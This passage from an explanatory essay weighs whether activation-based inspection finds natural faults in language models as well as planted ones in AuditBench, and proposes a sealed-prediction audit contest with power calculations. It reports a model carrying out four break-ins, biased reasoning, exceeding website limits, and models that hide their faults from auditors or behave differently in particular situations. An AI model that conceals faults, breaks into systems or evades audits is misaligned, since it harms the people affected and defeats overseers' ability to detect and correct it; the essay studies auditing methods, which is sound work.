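The contests may overstate how well inspection would find faults that arise by accident. Narrow training can leave an unusually clear trace in the activations, so Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault that emerged more diffusely might be harder to audit. Even among planted faults, success depended heavily on how the model learned the fault. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, and nobody knows which group future commercial models will resemble.

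A natural fault may also have no clear origin. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on. Comparing versions of the model from before and after one training stage might therefore reveal very little.

In another respect, planted faults are harder to find, because the models in AuditBench had learned to hide theirs. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done in the four break-ins. A log search works well on a model that acts openly but would work less well on one that disguised its actions, and advocates of inspection worry most about such models.

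Inspection may also miss faults that appear only in particular situations. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Activations depend on the input, so inspecting the model on ordinary prompts might have missed the fault too. In AuditBench, the autoencoder and the activation oracle read activations from 50 general questions, so they can reveal a fault only if it leaves some trace on questions like these. An auditor who has already thought of the dangerous situation can test it directly. Inspection would have an advantage if it could detect a general trait, such as recklessness, before anyone found the situation that brings it out.

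### A contest over natural faults

Anthropic could begin with a version of Mythos 5 from before the break-ins. The auditors would be AI agents whose training data ended before July 2026, so they couldn't have read about the incidents. All would have the same budget and the best prompting tools, but only half could also read activations and compare the model with earlier versions. Each group would list the faults it expected and the situations in which they would appear. The organisers would include models without the known faults and deduct points for false alarms, which AuditBench did not do.

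One model isn't enough to answer the question, so developers would have to repeat the contest before each release. Both groups would seal their predictions, and independent reviewers would compare them with six months of logs from real use. Neither group could tailor its methods to a planted fault, because nobody would know the answers in advance.

Each group in the contest would have to search for about 170 faults to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 50 percent from one of 35 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Serious incidents are too rare to provide that many, since Anthropic found only four in its scan of 481 million transcripts. The reviewers would therefore have to count minor faults too, such as exceeding a website's limits, and check separately whether success at finding these carried over to the few serious ones.

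If the group with activations found more faults without raising more false alarms, developers would have good reason to make inspection a condition of release. If it found no more, then at least for faults that eventually appear in logs, they could limit inspection to measuring evaluation awareness. The reviewers too would miss any faults that a model concealed for the whole six months, so developers would still need contests with planted faults.
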